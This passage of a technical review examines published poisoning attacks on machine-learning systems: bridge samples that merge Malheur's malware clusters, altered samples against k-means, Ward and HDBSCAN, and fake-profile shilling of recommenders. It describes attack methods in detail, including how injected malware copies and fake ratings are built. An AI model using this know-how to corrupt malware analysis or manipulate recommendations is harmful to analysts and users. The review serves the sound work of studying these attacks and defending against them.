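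Each program runs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that logs the program's system calls (its requests to the operating system, such as moving a file). Malheur receives the log as a sequence of short codes. The analyst chooses how much detail to keep, from only the type of call to the names of the files involved.

Next, Malheur notes which short runs of q consecutive events occur in the log. Each possible run is one dimension of a vector, with a 1 if the run occurs and a 0 if it does not. Malheur then scales the vector to length one, because otherwise long and short logs would be hard to compare. If one program has p different runs, another has r, and they share c of them, the distance between them is

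d = √(2 − 2c/√(pr)).

This is 0 for two programs with the same runs and √2, or about 1.41, for two that share none.

Malheur applies hierarchical clustering to these points. When new programs arrive, it first assigns any that are close enough to an existing cluster, then clusters only the rest. In the seven-day trial, it assigned 22,472 programs, or two thirds, to existing clusters.

### Why the ideal bridge may match no real program

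An attacker who solves the optimisation problem gets a list of feature values, and then needs a program that produces them. Finding that program is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. It was a minor issue with the web-traffic features in the 2013 study, but Malheur's features are harder to work with because each is either on or off.

Suppose q = 1, so that each run is a single action, and two programs each perform eight different actions, six of which they share. By the formula, they are 0.71 apart. The point halfway between them would be 0.35 from each, but its values for the four unshared actions would be half those of a program that performs them. No program could produce that point, because a program either performs an action or doesn't.

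Biggio and colleagues added two further restrictions. An injected sample has to be malicious, since a preliminary antivirus check might otherwise discard it before clustering. It therefore starts as a copy of a genuine malware sample, and the attacker may only add actions to it, because removing one could break the program. Every bridge point therefore contains all the actions of some genuine sample, so the attacker can't use a program with only the six shared actions.

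To approximate a midpoint, the attacker copies one of the two programs and adds actions from the other until the copy is about equally far from both. In the example, adding the two missing actions produces a program with ten actions that is 0.46 from each original. This is 65% of the distance between the originals, compared with 50% for a true midpoint. The new program still joins the two clusters because 0.46 is below the cut distance of 0.49.

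Programs that do very little are harder to bridge. If two programs perform three actions each and share two, they are 0.82 apart. A sample exactly halfway between them, 0.41 from each, would connect them at a cut distance of 0.49. But the closest different program to either of them has one extra action and is already 0.52 away, so no injected sample can connect them to anything at that cut. At a cut of 0.63, a single sample would be enough. The formula for the number of bridges, ⌈G/h⌉ − 1, therefore gives only a minimum, and some gaps cannot be bridged at all.

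Biggio and colleagues warn that a candidate may sometimes be farther from both neighbours than they are from each other. With these vectors and this distance formula, that cannot happen as long as the attacker adds only actions that the other program performs. But the candidate can still be farther away than the cut distance, in which case it forms its own cluster and connects nothing.

### The experiment

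The older data consisted of 3,131 samples that the makers of Malheur published in 2009. It was almost the same size as the reference set in Rieck and colleagues, which had 3,133 samples in 24 families. That reference set was real malware, but it was curated. Rieck and colleagues included only samples whose family a majority of six antivirus products agreed on, left out families with fewer than 20 samples, and capped large families at 300.

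The newer data had 657 samples from 2013, in five groups of 112 to 150. Biggio and colleagues chose the groups from the ten most common detections in a report by the antivirus company Kaspersky.

They split each dataset randomly in half. On the first half, they found the cut distance that gave the highest F-measure, which measures how well the clusters agree with antivirus labels. They then clustered the second half with that cut distance and injected samples into it, up to an attack fraction of 20%. They did this five times and averaged the results.

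| | Older data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in total | 3,131 | 657 |
| Samples in the attacked half | about 1,565 | about 329 |
| Different actions recorded | 85 | 78 |
| Average cut distance | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The experiment compared six ways of choosing injected samples. Three were the bridge rules from 2013, called Best, Hard and Soft. A fourth worked like Best but picked the bridge that lowered the F-measure most, which requires the family labels. The other two copied a random malware sample and added random actions to it. In one, the attacker did this once, and in the other, the attacker made several attempts and kept the most damaging result.

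The paper describes these changes as edits to the features of existing samples. It does not report building the modified programs and running them through the sandbox. Such programs are plausible because the attacker can only add actions, but the experiment did not test whether they would run and produce the intended log.

### Forty clusters become one

On the older data, the Best rule and the F-measure rule both cut the number of clusters from 40 to 5 at an attack fraction of 2%. At 5%, all the samples were in one cluster. The Hard and Soft rules needed slightly more injected samples for similar results.

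These percentages correspond to few samples. With 1,565 genuine samples, an attack fraction of 2% is about 32 injected samples. Going from 40 clusters to 5 takes 35 merges, so the attacker needed roughly one sample per merge. The attacker can use slightly fewer samples than merges because one sample can join more than two clusters if it lies close to all of them. An attack fraction of 5% is about 82 samples for 39 merges. The last four merges may have taken up to 50 samples, which suggests that the remaining five clusters were much farther apart.

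Single random samples did nothing, as in the 2013 malware experiment. Keeping the best of several random attempts did slightly better.

The attack was weaker on the newer data. The bridge rules merged some clusters, but eventually adding more samples had no effect, because the candidates were too far from the samples they were meant to connect. Biggio and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of features may have given the attacker fewer ways to build a bridge. This is possible, but 78 features is only slightly fewer than 85, and the looser cut distance should have made bridging easier. The search rules may also be partly responsible, since they try only one candidate per gap and could stall even when a bridge exists.

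The labels make the newer result harder to interpret. *ClarAVy* (2025), which presents a tool for naming malware families, defines a family as malicious files that come from the same source code. Two of the five groups in the newer data are called "DangerousObject.Multi.Generic" and "Trojan.Win32.Generic". These look like catch-all names, and they cover 249 of the 657 samples. If such a group contains several unrelated programs, a good clustering should split it, which will lower the F-measure.

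### Why the clusters merged this time

The 2013 attack mostly split clusters into fragments because the experimenters re-cut the tree after every injection. The 2014 experiments kept the cut distance fixed, so every successful bridge merged clusters permanently.

The 2014 paper's general description of the attack repeats the 2013 rule of re-cutting the tree, but its account of the experiment describes a fixed cut. The results only make sense with a fixed cut. If the 40 clusters roughly matched the 24 families in the reference set, merging everything into one cluster would give a distance d of about 1,520 from the original clustering. Cutting the tree low enough to put every sample in its own cluster would give only about 385. An algorithm free to choose the cut that minimised d would have found a distance at least that low, so it would never have produced a single cluster.

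A fixed cut gives the attacker an advantage they lacked in the 2013 experiment, but it is closer to how an analyst would use the tool.

### What does a distance of 250 mean?

The Best rule produces a distance of 250 on the newer data. Biggio and colleagues read this as 250 changed pairs, but their formula gives 31,250 pairs. Readers can tell from their plots which number is right.

The experiment evidently used the formula as printed, and the sentence about 250 pairs is a slip. The scale for d in their plot of the older data ends at 1,600, and the distance from the formula can't exceed 1,565. A count of pairs would be far off the scale, because merging 1,565 samples from 40 clusters into one changes at least 60,000 pairs, whatever the cluster sizes.

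The F-measure supports this, though less conclusively. Its scale for the newer data runs from 52% to 72%. If four of the five families had merged and the fifth had stayed separate, d would be about 236 and the F-measure about 57%, within that range. If only 250 pairs had changed, the damage could be as small as merging two clusters of 16 programs each, which lowers precision by at most five percentage points. A larger drop would be possible only if the attack had merged many tiny clusters. The attack on the newer data therefore did considerable damage before it stalled, changing more than half of all pairs.

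### How far was this from Malheur in normal use?

The attacker had perfect knowledge, including the exact samples in the attacked half and the cut distance. Biggio and colleagues used the simplest version of the features, which were single system calls (q = 1) identified only by type. Rieck and colleagues preferred pairs of consecutive calls, and for the seven-day trial they included some of each call's details. With those settings, 1,000 programs easily produce more than 100,000 different features.

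Rieck and colleagues argue that including details makes the tool harder to fool, because a program that imitates another family has to make valid calls and so ends up doing real malicious things. Biggio and colleagues reply that earlier researchers had created artificial sequences of system calls, and that a malware writer controls the program's behaviour completely. But a bridge needs more control than imitation does. Inserting one call into a sequence creates two new pairs and may break up an old one, so the attacker can no longer switch on features one at a time. On the other hand, a larger set of features may offer more intermediate points. Neither paper tested the bridge attack with the richer features.

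The experiment differed most from normal use of Malheur in its clustering method. To save time, Malheur usually picks a small set of representative samples, called prototypes, clusters them with complete-linkage, and assigns every other sample to the cluster of its nearest prototype. Biggio and colleagues turned prototypes off and used single-linkage, which Malheur also supports. They explain that prototypes would act as a kind of complete-linkage step and require a substantially different attack, which they left to future work.

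A total collapse is much harder to cause in the usual setup. If every sample is within a distance a of its prototype, and complete-linkage merges prototypes only up to a distance b, then two samples in the same cluster are at most b + 2a apart. Injected samples can't change this limit while a and b stay fixed. They could still split families or become prototypes, since the method for choosing prototypes always takes the sample farthest from those already chosen and so tends to pick unusual ones.

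Malheur assigns new programs to existing clusters before it clusters the rest, which also changes the attack. If a bridge point (a modified copy of genuine malware) lies close to a known cluster, Malheur will assign it there. The attacker would have more influence over new families, which have no clusters yet. Damage to a new family could last, because Malheur saves the prototypes of each new cluster and uses them on later days.

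It is still common to filter out known malware with a classifier and then cluster the rest. In *Clustering Malware at Scale*, Mocko and colleagues (2025) describe this as the usual way to find new malware families. An attacker's samples would have to get past the classifier, but those that did would make up a larger share of the data being clustered.

### Has anyone tried it on newer tools?

Later work often cites the Malheur result, but it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the attack on a current malware-clustering tool. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes the collapse from 40 clusters to one in its review of earlier research. It also covers attacks on malware detectors trained on labelled examples. In one attack, injected training data caused a detector to classify chosen types of malware as harmless while it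 stayed accurate on other malware.

*Malware Clustering in the Wild* (Raguvir S, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes malware designed to evade or poison clustering as "an emerging concern" and leaves it to future research. It reports that the most common algorithm is now K-means, which groups samples around a chosen number of centres, and that one project clustered more than 600,000 pieces of ransomware using a method based on the density of samples. The 2014 experiment did not test either kind of algorithm.

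Family labels often come from a source other than clustering. Examining one sample by hand can take an analyst hours or days, so *ClarAVy* combines the verdicts of many antivirus products into a probable family name with a confidence score. An attacker would have to influence those verdicts to corrupt the labels, and a bridge between two clusters is not designed to do that.

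## Are other clustering algorithms safer, and must the attacker know the system?

At the end of their 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that algorithms based on averages, such as k-means, or on density estimates would resist poisoning better than single-linkage, though they might not resist attempts to hide chosen samples any better. They said their results could not settle the matter. Later attacks give little support to the conjecture about density, but the one about averages has held up better, particularly for k-means.

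### Density makes a bridge more expensive

DBSCAN is the best-known density-based algorithm. The analyst sets a radius ε and a number minPts. A sample is a core point if at least minPts samples, counting itself, lie within ε of it. DBSCAN puts core points that are no more than ε apart into the same cluster. It adds any other sample within ε of a core point to that point's cluster and labels the rest as noise.

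A lone point in the middle of a gap usually connects nothing, because it has too few neighbours to be a core point. But an attacker can add the neighbours too. Placing minPts points at each position where single-linkage, with a cut distance of ε, would need one bridge point is always enough, so the attacker needs at most minPts times as many points. If the nearest core points of two clusters are 10 apart, ε is 2.2 and minPts is 5, the attacker needs at most 20 points instead of four. With 100,000 genuine samples, 20 points is an attack fraction of 0.02%.

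Crussell and Kegelmeyer attacked DBSCAN in 2015 by building bridges between clusters. Their attacker has perfect knowledge and can choose which clusters to merge, according to *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020). An obvious target would be AnDarwin, a tool that clusters Android apps to find plagiarised ones. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) uses it as its example of a system that a dishonest developer would want to mislead.

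### Altering samples instead of adding them

In most of the later attacks, the attacker alters the features of some existing samples they control, and the size of the dataset stays the same. A plagiarist whose apps are already in the collection can do this. The malware writer of the earlier sections can't edit anyone else's files, so they could use such an attack only on files they had submitted themselves.

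Altering a sample is like deleting it and adding a different one. The deletion alone can do damage, by opening a gap or shifting a cluster's average. Researchers usually score attacks that alter samples on the whole dataset, whereas Biggio and colleagues left injected samples out of their distance d. An altered sample that changes cluster therefore counts as damage, even if every other sample stays in its cluster.

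There are no injected samples here, so the percentages below are altered samples divided by all samples, unless stated otherwise.

### One altered sample against k-means and Ward

Chhabra and colleagues allow the attacker to alter just one sample. The attacker has the data and an approximate version of the distance measure, but doesn't know which clustering algorithm the analyst uses. The attacker must still be able to submit altered data and see the resulting clusters, because the search tests each candidate alteration this way.

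The attack works on two clusters at a time. The attacker picks the sample in the first cluster that lies closest to the centre of the second, then uses a gradient-free search to look for the change to this sample that moves the clustering farthest from the original, measured by the same distance d that Biggio and colleagues used. The attacker limits how much each feature may change so that the altered sample does not look like an outlier, which here means that it must be less extreme than the most extreme tenth of the data.

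K-means assigns each sample to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats. Chhabra and colleagues prove that one altered sample can make it misplace another. Suppose the first cluster has n₁ samples with centre c₁, and the attacker moves its sample x to the centre of the second cluster. The second centre stays where it was. The first centre loses x from its average and shifts by

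(x − c₁)/(n₁ − 1)

in the direction away from x. The boundary between the clusters lies halfway between the two centres, so it moves towards the first cluster, and a sample that was just inside may now fall outside. The proof shows that such a sample may exist, without guaranteeing one in every dataset.

The effect should be small because of the division by n₁ − 1, and it was. In a set of 140 wheat kernels with seven measurements each, k-means moved two samples to the wrong cluster, including the altered one. In a set of 400 recorded hand postures, it moved five, again including the altered one.

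Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering, did worse. It merges whichever two clusters would least increase the squared distances of samples from their cluster's centre, so it also relies on averages. Altering one image of a handwritten 4 made 24 of 363 images change cluster, and altering a 9 moved 21 of 354. Those images have only 64 pixels each. On the larger MNIST images, the numbers were 11 and 2 out of 400. Ward's method may be more fragile because it never revisits a merge. If the altered image changes an early merge, a whole group of images can end up in the wrong cluster, whereas k-means reconsiders every sample in each round.

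Cinà and colleagues later found that some of the altered pixels in these image experiments were brighter than the image format allows, for example above 255 on MNIST. The samples passed the outlier test but could not exist as images. When they cut the pixels back to the permitted range, the attack on the 4s moved 21 images instead of 24, and its MNIST counterpart moved 9 instead of 11. The invalid pixels therefore account for only a little of the damage in those two cases.

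### Searching without knowing the algorithm

Cinà and colleagues wanted an attack that works on any clustering algorithm and can alter many samples at once. Their attacker has the full table of data and can query the algorithm, but knows nothing about how it works. They measure the damage with the adjusted mutual information, or AMI. For two clusterings U and V of the same samples,

AMI(U, V) = (MI(U, V) − E[MI(U, V)]) / (max{H(U), H(V)} − E[MI(U, V)]).

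MI measures how much a sample's cluster in U reveals about its cluster in V. E[MI] is the MI expected by chance, and H is the entropy, which is higher when a clustering has more clusters of similar size. Identical clusterings have an AMI of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. A successful attack therefore lowers the AMI but raises the distance d.

The attacker tries to minimise the sum of the AMI and a penalty, which is the number of altered entries in the table multiplied by the size of the largest alteration. It searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate alterations, combines and randomly changes them, and uses one query for each new candidate. Cinà and colleagues prove that the algorithm would almost surely find the best attack if it ran forever, but in the main experiments it stopped after 110 queries. To make progress in so few queries, they let it move samples only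 in the general direction of the target cluster's centre, which they concede may exclude better attacks.

Researchers attacked k-means++ (k-means with carefully chosen starting centres), Ward's method and spectral clustering, which first converts the data into a graph of similarities. The largest test used 800 FashionMNIST images of ankle boots and 800 of shirts. The attacker altered between 1% and 60% of the boots, or at most 30% of all images. The AMI fell steadily for all three algorithms as the alterations grew, and spectral clustering did worse than k-means++. Similar attacks worked on 1,600 photographs from three classes of CIFAR-10 and on 1,400 newsgroup posts. Each clustering of the posts was the best of several runs, which helps against random noise but did not stop the attack.

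In the k-means experiments that altered a single sample, the genetic search misplaced two samples in the wheat kernel data and five in the hand posture data. Chhabra and colleagues had misplaced the same numbers, but by changing more features. Since two different searches got the same results, the limit probably comes from the algorithm and the data, at least on these two small datasets. The genetic search did improve on the earlier attack against Ward's method. On MNIST 3s and 2s, it moved 12 images instead of 2, while altering about 30 pixels instead of 413.

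So an attacker doesn't have to know the algorithm, but without that knowledge needs a way to resubmit the whole dataset many times, 110 in this case. Someone who clusters files in private won't give an outsider that access. The attack is better suited to an online clustering service, or to an attacker who has guessed the algorithm and runs a copy.

### Sonic: avoiding the repeated clustering

Each query in these attacks re-clusters the entire dataset, which is slow for density-based algorithms because their running time can grow with the square of the number of samples. *Sonic* (Villani et al., preprint 2024, published 2026) speeds up the search by recomputing only what the attacker has changed.

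Sonic's main target is HDBSCAN\*, a successor of DBSCAN that chooses the radius separately for different parts of the data. If minPts is 1, HDBSCAN\* can imitate single-linkage, so the two are closely related. Sonic uses FISHDBC as a surrogate for HDBSCAN\*, and it gives approximately the same clusters. FISHDBC stores a network of links between nearby samples, so it can add new samples without starting again.

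Let D_c be the samples that the attacker can't touch, D_p the samples that the attacker controls, and ε now the table of alterations (not DBSCAN's radius). The attacker minimises

AMI(clusters of D_c ∪ D_p, clusters of D_c ∪ (D_p + ε)) + λ‖ε‖₀,

where no entry of ε may exceed a limit δ. The term ‖ε‖₀ counts the altered entries, and λ sets how much each one costs. The search then runs as follows:

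1. Cluster D_c with FISHDBC and save the result.
2. Add the unaltered D_p to a copy of this result. The clusters that come out are the reference.
3. Apply the current alterations to D_p, add the altered samples to a fresh copy, and compute the score.
4. Pick an earlier candidate at random, with better scores more likely, and mix its entries with those of the current one.
5. Move some of the entries towards the nearest sample in the clusters under attack, and reset a few to zero so that features which don't matter stay unaltered.
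6. Repeat from step 3, 110 times in all, and keep the candidate with the best score.

The printed settings can't be quite right. With λ at 0.1, altering ten entries would add a penalty of 1, as much as the entire possible gain from lowering the AMI from 1 to 0. An attacker would then do best to alter almost nothing, even in a set of thousands of images. The experiments presumably used a scaled count.

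Sonic uses no gradients and treats the clustering as a black box during the search, but Villani and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the target algorithm works. They use this knowledge to pick a surrogate that resembles it. The attacker also needs all of D_c. An outsider would usually know less about both the algorithm and the data.

### How fast and how damaging is it?

Villani and colleagues compared Sonic with SlowP, their name for the earlier genetic attack that re-clusters all the data. They used 0s and 4s from MNIST, dresses and ankle boots from FashionMNIST, and cars and frogs from CIFAR-10, keeping the 2,000 images closest to the centre of each class. They also used about 2,300 posts on four topics from 20 Newsgroups, and tried to merge the baseball posts with the Christianity posts.

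When the attacker altered 1% of the samples, Sonic was on average 27 times faster than SlowP on MNIST and 84 times faster on CIFAR-10. At 10%, it was 8 to 10 times faster on MNIST and 22 times faster on CIFAR-10. The advantage shrinks because Sonic has to re-insert every altered sample in each round. With fewer than about 500 samples or 200 features, Sonic was no faster than SlowP, and sometimes slower.

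The faster attack did nearly as much damage as the slower one. On all four datasets, the AMI of HDBSCAN\* fell along nearly the same trend line under both attacks. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, altering many images slightly did more harm than altering a few heavily. On the newsgroup posts, the two approaches were about equally effective.

Villani and colleagues then gave the altered samples to algorithms that the attack had not been prepared for, to test transfer. The table shows the AMI between the clusterings with and without the attack, using the surrogate that imitates HDBSCAN\*. A low number means heavy damage. (The published version labels both sets of results as 20 Newsgroups, but the preprint identifies the first as MNIST.)

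| Target algorithm | MNIST, 1% altered, δ = 0.2 | MNIST, 10%, δ = 0.5 | Newsgroups, 5%, δ = 0.2 | Newsgroups, 10%, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN\* | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN\* | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single-linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Complete-linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Average-linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ward | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

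DBSCAN\* is a variant of DBSCAN that treats fringe samples as noise, and average-linkage merges clusters by the average distance between their members.

Altering about 40 of 4,000 MNIST images destroyed the HDBSCAN\* clustering, which is the strongest evidence against the conjecture that density-based methods are robust. The rows for DBSCAN\* and single-linkage are harder to interpret because their scores are the same for weak and strong attacks. The weakest attack may already do all the damage possible. But merging two of four equal topics would by itself give an AMI of about 0.75, so a score of 0.20 means that much more changed than the merger the attacker wanted. These algorithms may have grouped the posts poorly even before the attack, in which case small changes could have large effects. Villani and colleagues report the quality of the clean clusters only for HDBSCAN\* and FISHDBC, so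 this remains possible.

Ward, complete-linkage and average-linkage may have clustered every untouched MNIST image correctly despite their AMI scores of 0.69. The attacker had altered 10% of the images, and the AMI would be about 0.69 if 7% of the images moved from one of two equal clusters to the other. Misplacing most of the altered images would therefore be enough to produce these scores.

This does not make Ward's method safe, because it resists samples prepared for HDBSCAN\* much better than samples prepared for Ward's method itself. On the newsgroup posts with the stronger setting, SlowP lowered its AMI to 0.58, compared with 0.93 for Sonic. If all the altered posts had moved to the other topic, the AMI would have been about 0.85, so SlowP must have displaced untouched posts as well. When Chhabra and colleagues altered a single image of a 4, 24 images changed cluster, which corresponds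 to an AMI of about 0.70.

### What must the attacker still know?

Transfer also depends on the choice of surrogate. When Villani and colleagues prepared the newsgroup attack on a surrogate that imitated DBSCAN\*, HDBSCAN\* kept an AMI of 0.96 instead of 0.49, even at the stronger setting. An attack may therefore have almost no effect if the surrogate imitates a related algorithm rather than the target itself.

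All of these attackers had the data. Cinà and colleagues relaxed this assumption in one experiment, using two separate sets of 1,600 images of boots and shirts from FashionMNIST. They prepared the altered samples on one set and tested them on the other, where they still lowered the quality of the clusters. This suggests that similar data may be enough for an attack, although both sets came from the same two classes of the same collection. A malware writer's substitute data would probably match the analyst's files less closely.

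The altered images also fooled classifiers trained on 60,000 FashionMNIST images. Those classifiers had finished training before they saw the altered images, so this kind of transfer was evasion rather than poisoning.

### Deep clustering and fairness constraints

Deep clustering uses a neural network to turn each sample into a shorter list of features, either before or while forming the clusters. In 2024, Zhang and Tang introduced a poisoning attack on these models. Villani and colleagues say that it exploits the robust features of each cluster and that its targets include deep k-means and VaDE, which combines a neural network with a probabilistic model of the clusters. Clustering can also be vulnerable when the network is trained separately. All the CIFAR-10 experiments above clustered features from a pretrained image-recognition network. Those features gave cleaner clusters, but Cinà and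 colleagues found that the clusters were still vulnerable, and the gap between k-means++ and spectral clustering grew.

Fairness-constrained clustering takes each person's group membership as an additional input, which an attacker can corrupt. The algorithm may require, for example, that each cluster contain men and women in roughly the same proportions as the whole dataset. An attacker who falsifies a few of the group entries changes which clusterings satisfy this requirement, without moving any sample.

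### What can be compared?

| Algorithm | What the attacker does | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|
| Single-linkage, Biggio and colleagues | adds up to 10 images to 990 digits, with perfect knowledge | 3 clusters become 100 |
| HDBSCAN\*, Villani and colleagues | alters 1% of about 4,000 digits, knowing the algorithm and the data | AMI 0.15 |
| Ward, Villani and colleagues | receives 10% altered digits prepared for HDBSCAN\* | AMI 0.69 |
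| Ward, Chhabra and colleagues | alters 1 of 354 to 400 digits, using queries | 2 to 24 images change cluster |
| K-means, Chhabra and colleagues | alters 1 of 140 kernels or 400 postures, using queries | 2 or 5 samples change cluster, including the altered one |
| K-means++, Ward and spectral, Cinà and colleagues | alters 1% to 60% of one FashionMNIST class, using 110 queries | AMI falls as the alterations grow |

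The table does not support a ranking of the algorithms from weakest to strongest. Sonic's transfer test did not include k-means, so none of these experiments ran the same attack on k-means and HDBSCAN\*. The single-sample results for k-means and Ward come from different datasets, with seven or nine features for k-means and at least 64 for Ward. The damage figures for added and altered samples also differ in whether they include the attacker's own samples. The limit δ means something different for a pixel than for a number computed from a newsgroup post, so equal values of δ do not make two attacks equally strong.

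Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. When Cinà and colleagues attacked both spectral clustering and k-means++ directly, spectral clustering degraded more. In Sonic's transfer test, complete-linkage, average-linkage and Ward kept more of their clusters than HDBSCAN\*, but the samples used against those three were designed for a different algorithm.

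## How do fake users shift a factorisation-based recommender?

Researchers began attacking recommenders about ten years before the clustering experiments of 2013. An author or a film distributor has a motive for such an attack, because they earn more when a recommender suggests their work to more people. These attacks are usually called shilling, after the shill who poses as a satisfied customer. The early attackers designed fake profiles by hand and aimed them at recommenders that compare users with one another. Li and colleagues later computed fake ratings for matrix factorisation, where a fake user influences other people's predictions less directly.

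### Posing as a like-minded reader

To predict Alice's rating of a book, a user-based recommender finds the k users who have rated the book and whose past ratings correlate most closely with hers. It takes a weighted average of how far each of them rated the book above or below their own average, and adds this to Alice's average rating.

*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) gives a small example in which Alice and seven other readers rate books from 0 to 1. For simplicity, the system copies the rating of the reader whose ratings correlate most closely with Alice's. That reader, with a correlation of 0.97, gave the sixth book 0, so the system predicts that Alice will dislike it. The book's author, Eve, then adds five fake profiles, each of which copies a genuine reader's ratings but gives the sixth book a 1. One of them copies Alice herself,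 so it becomes her closest match and the prediction changes from 0 to 1. Using three neighbours would not protect Alice, because two of the three closest would be fake.

Eve needs to know everyone's ratings for this attack. *Collaborative recommendation* (O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues, 2004) had formalised this perfect-knowledge attack in two forms, a push attack that raises the predictions for an item and a nuke attack that lowers them. *Recommender Systems* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2005) reports that attacks still succeed when the attacker knows little about the ratings.

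A shilling profile gives the target item the highest or lowest possible rating. It also needs ratings of other items, called filler items, because a user-based recommender cannot find a profile similar to Alice's if the two have no rated items in common. The designs differ mainly in their fillers:

| Profile | Filler ratings | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | drawn around the average of all ratings | the overall average and spread |
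| Average | drawn around each item's own average | the average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | top marks for a few famous items, random for the rest | which items are famous |
| Segment | top marks for items that one audience likes, usually the lowest mark for the rest | what that audience likes |

### A hundred fake profiles among 7,463 users

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested random and average profiles on data from MovieLens, their research group's film recommendation site. The data held about a million ratings, from 1 to 5, of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. The attacker pushed or nuked 22 films at once, using 25, 50 or 100 fake profiles (attack fractions of 0.3% to 1.3%).

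Lam and Riedl also measured how many of the 22 target films appeared in a user's top 40 recommendations, because half of all recommendation searches on the site ended within the first 40 films. The table shows the push attacks, with top-40 counts calculated from the percentage increases in the paper.

| Fake profiles | User-based: rise in predicted rating | User-based: targets in top 40 | Item-based: rise in predicted rating | Item-based: targets in top 40 |
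|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.57 | – | 0.24 |
| 25 random | 0.50 | 4.6 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 100 random | 0.83 | 10.0 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| 25 average | 1.03 | 7.9 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 100 average | 1.30 | 11.5 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Twenty-five average profiles raised the user-based recommender's predictions more than 100 random profiles did, probably because most people like well-liked films, so a profile built from each film's average rating resembles almost anyone's. With 100 average profiles, the target films took up more than a quarter of each user's top 40. But the recommender's mean error on other ratings grew by at most 0.023 points in any experiment, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily have missed the attack.

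The attack fractions are shares of accounts, so they understate the attacker's share of the data. Each fake profile rated every film, whereas a genuine user had rated 134 on average. One hundred fake profiles therefore contributed about 340,000 ratings, a quarter of all the ratings in the system. Lam and Riedl acknowledge that an operator could spot such prolific users. But the attack doesn't depend on them. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) reported that average profiles with only a small subset of the items can work just as well against a user-based recommender.

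When Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours instead of 20, the recommender became slightly easier to attack. This suggests that the damage was not simply due to fake users displacing a small group of neighbours. They also found that films with few ratings gained the most places in the user-based top 40. This makes new releases an attractive target, since they have few ratings and often sell at a premium.

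### Reaching horror fans

The last two columns of the table are for an item-based recommender, which compares films instead of users. To predict Alice's rating of a film, it finds films that other people have rated similarly to that one and averages Alice's ratings of them. Fake users can change which films the recommender treats as similar, but not Alice's ratings. Random and average profiles are poorly suited to this because they don't tie the target film to any particular films.

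Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment profile to create such a tie. They used a smaller MovieLens dataset, with 943 users and 1,682 films, and defined horror fans as users who had rated at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds* 4 or 5. Each fake profile gave the highest rating to horror films and the target, and the lowest to other films. The recommender then treated the target as similar to films that horror fans had rated highly.

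Adding fake profiles equal to only 1% of the total, or about nine accounts, made the target film appear far more often in horror fans' recommendations. The effect across all users was smaller. The attack shifted the fans' predictions more than an average attack did, although the attacker needed to know only a handful of popular horror films. It also worked on a broader group, users who had liked just two of the five films.

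Recommenders that summarise their users have looked more stable than nearest-neighbour recommenders, which compare users one by one. Mobasher and colleagues, in *Model-Based Collaborative Filtering as a Defense Against Profile Injection Attacks*, tested one that groups users by k-means and another that uses a statistical model called PLSA. Both resisted fake profiles much better than nearest neighbours did. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* similarly finds two other classes of algorithm more robust than nearest neighbours. Matrix factorisation also summarises its users, so it might share some of this stability, depending on how far its vectors move when fake ratings are added.

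### Filling in the table by alternating minimisation

Matrix factorisation gives each user i a short vector u_i and each film j a short vector v_j. To predict a rating, it multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. Ratings here run from −2 to 2. If a user has the vector (1, −0.5) and a film has (1.2, 0.4), the predicted rating is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. The software fits the vectors to the known ratings, then uses them to fill in the missing ones. Nobody assigns meanings to the entries, though one might read these two as a taste for action and for romance.

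The vectors are the solution of

minimise Σ (r_ij − u_i·v_j)² + λ_U Σ‖u_i‖² + λ_V Σ‖v_j‖²,

where the first sum runs over the known ratings r_ij. The other two sums penalise long vectors, which could otherwise fit the known ratings closely and give wild predictions elsewhere. (Li and colleagues print 2λ instead of λ in this formula, but the conditions they derive from it fit the version above.)

Finding all the vectors at once is hard because the formula multiplies the user vectors by the film vectors, and both are unknown. But if the user vectors are fixed, finding each film's vector is a least-squares problem with an exact answer. The same holds for the user vectors if the film vectors are fixed. Alternating minimisation therefore starts with arbitrary user vectors, solves for the film vectors, uses those to solve for the user vectors, and repeats until the vectors barely change. The result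 can depend on the starting values.

### Filling in the table by nuclear-norm minimisation

The second method skips the vectors and looks for the completed table X directly. Any table is a sum of simple patterns, each of which pairs one set of user weights with one set of film weights. The strength of a pattern is its singular value, and the nuclear norm ‖X‖_* is the sum of all the strengths. The method solves

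minimise Σ (r_ij − X_ij)² + 2λ‖X‖_*,

again with the first sum over the known ratings. The penalty removes weak patterns, so the completed table contains only a few strong ones. A standard algorithm fills the empty cells with its current guess, splits the table into patterns, subtracts λ from every strength (setting any that would become negative to zero), and repeats. This problem has no misleading local solutions, but splitting a large table into patterns takes a lot of computation.

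Fake users can change which patterns survive and how strong they are. Suppose two genuine users have each rated two films +1, so the whole table is a single pattern of strength 2. Subtracting λ = 0.5 reduces the strength to 1.5, and every prediction is 0.75. If two fake users also rate both films +1, the pattern's strength is √8, or about 2.83, before the subtraction and 2.33 after it. The genuine users' predictions rise to 0.82, although their own ratings haven't changed.

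### One film, worked through

Alternating minimisation is easiest to follow when each vector has just one entry. The numbers here are invented for illustration. With the users fixed, a film's value is

v = Σ u·r / (λ + Σ u²),

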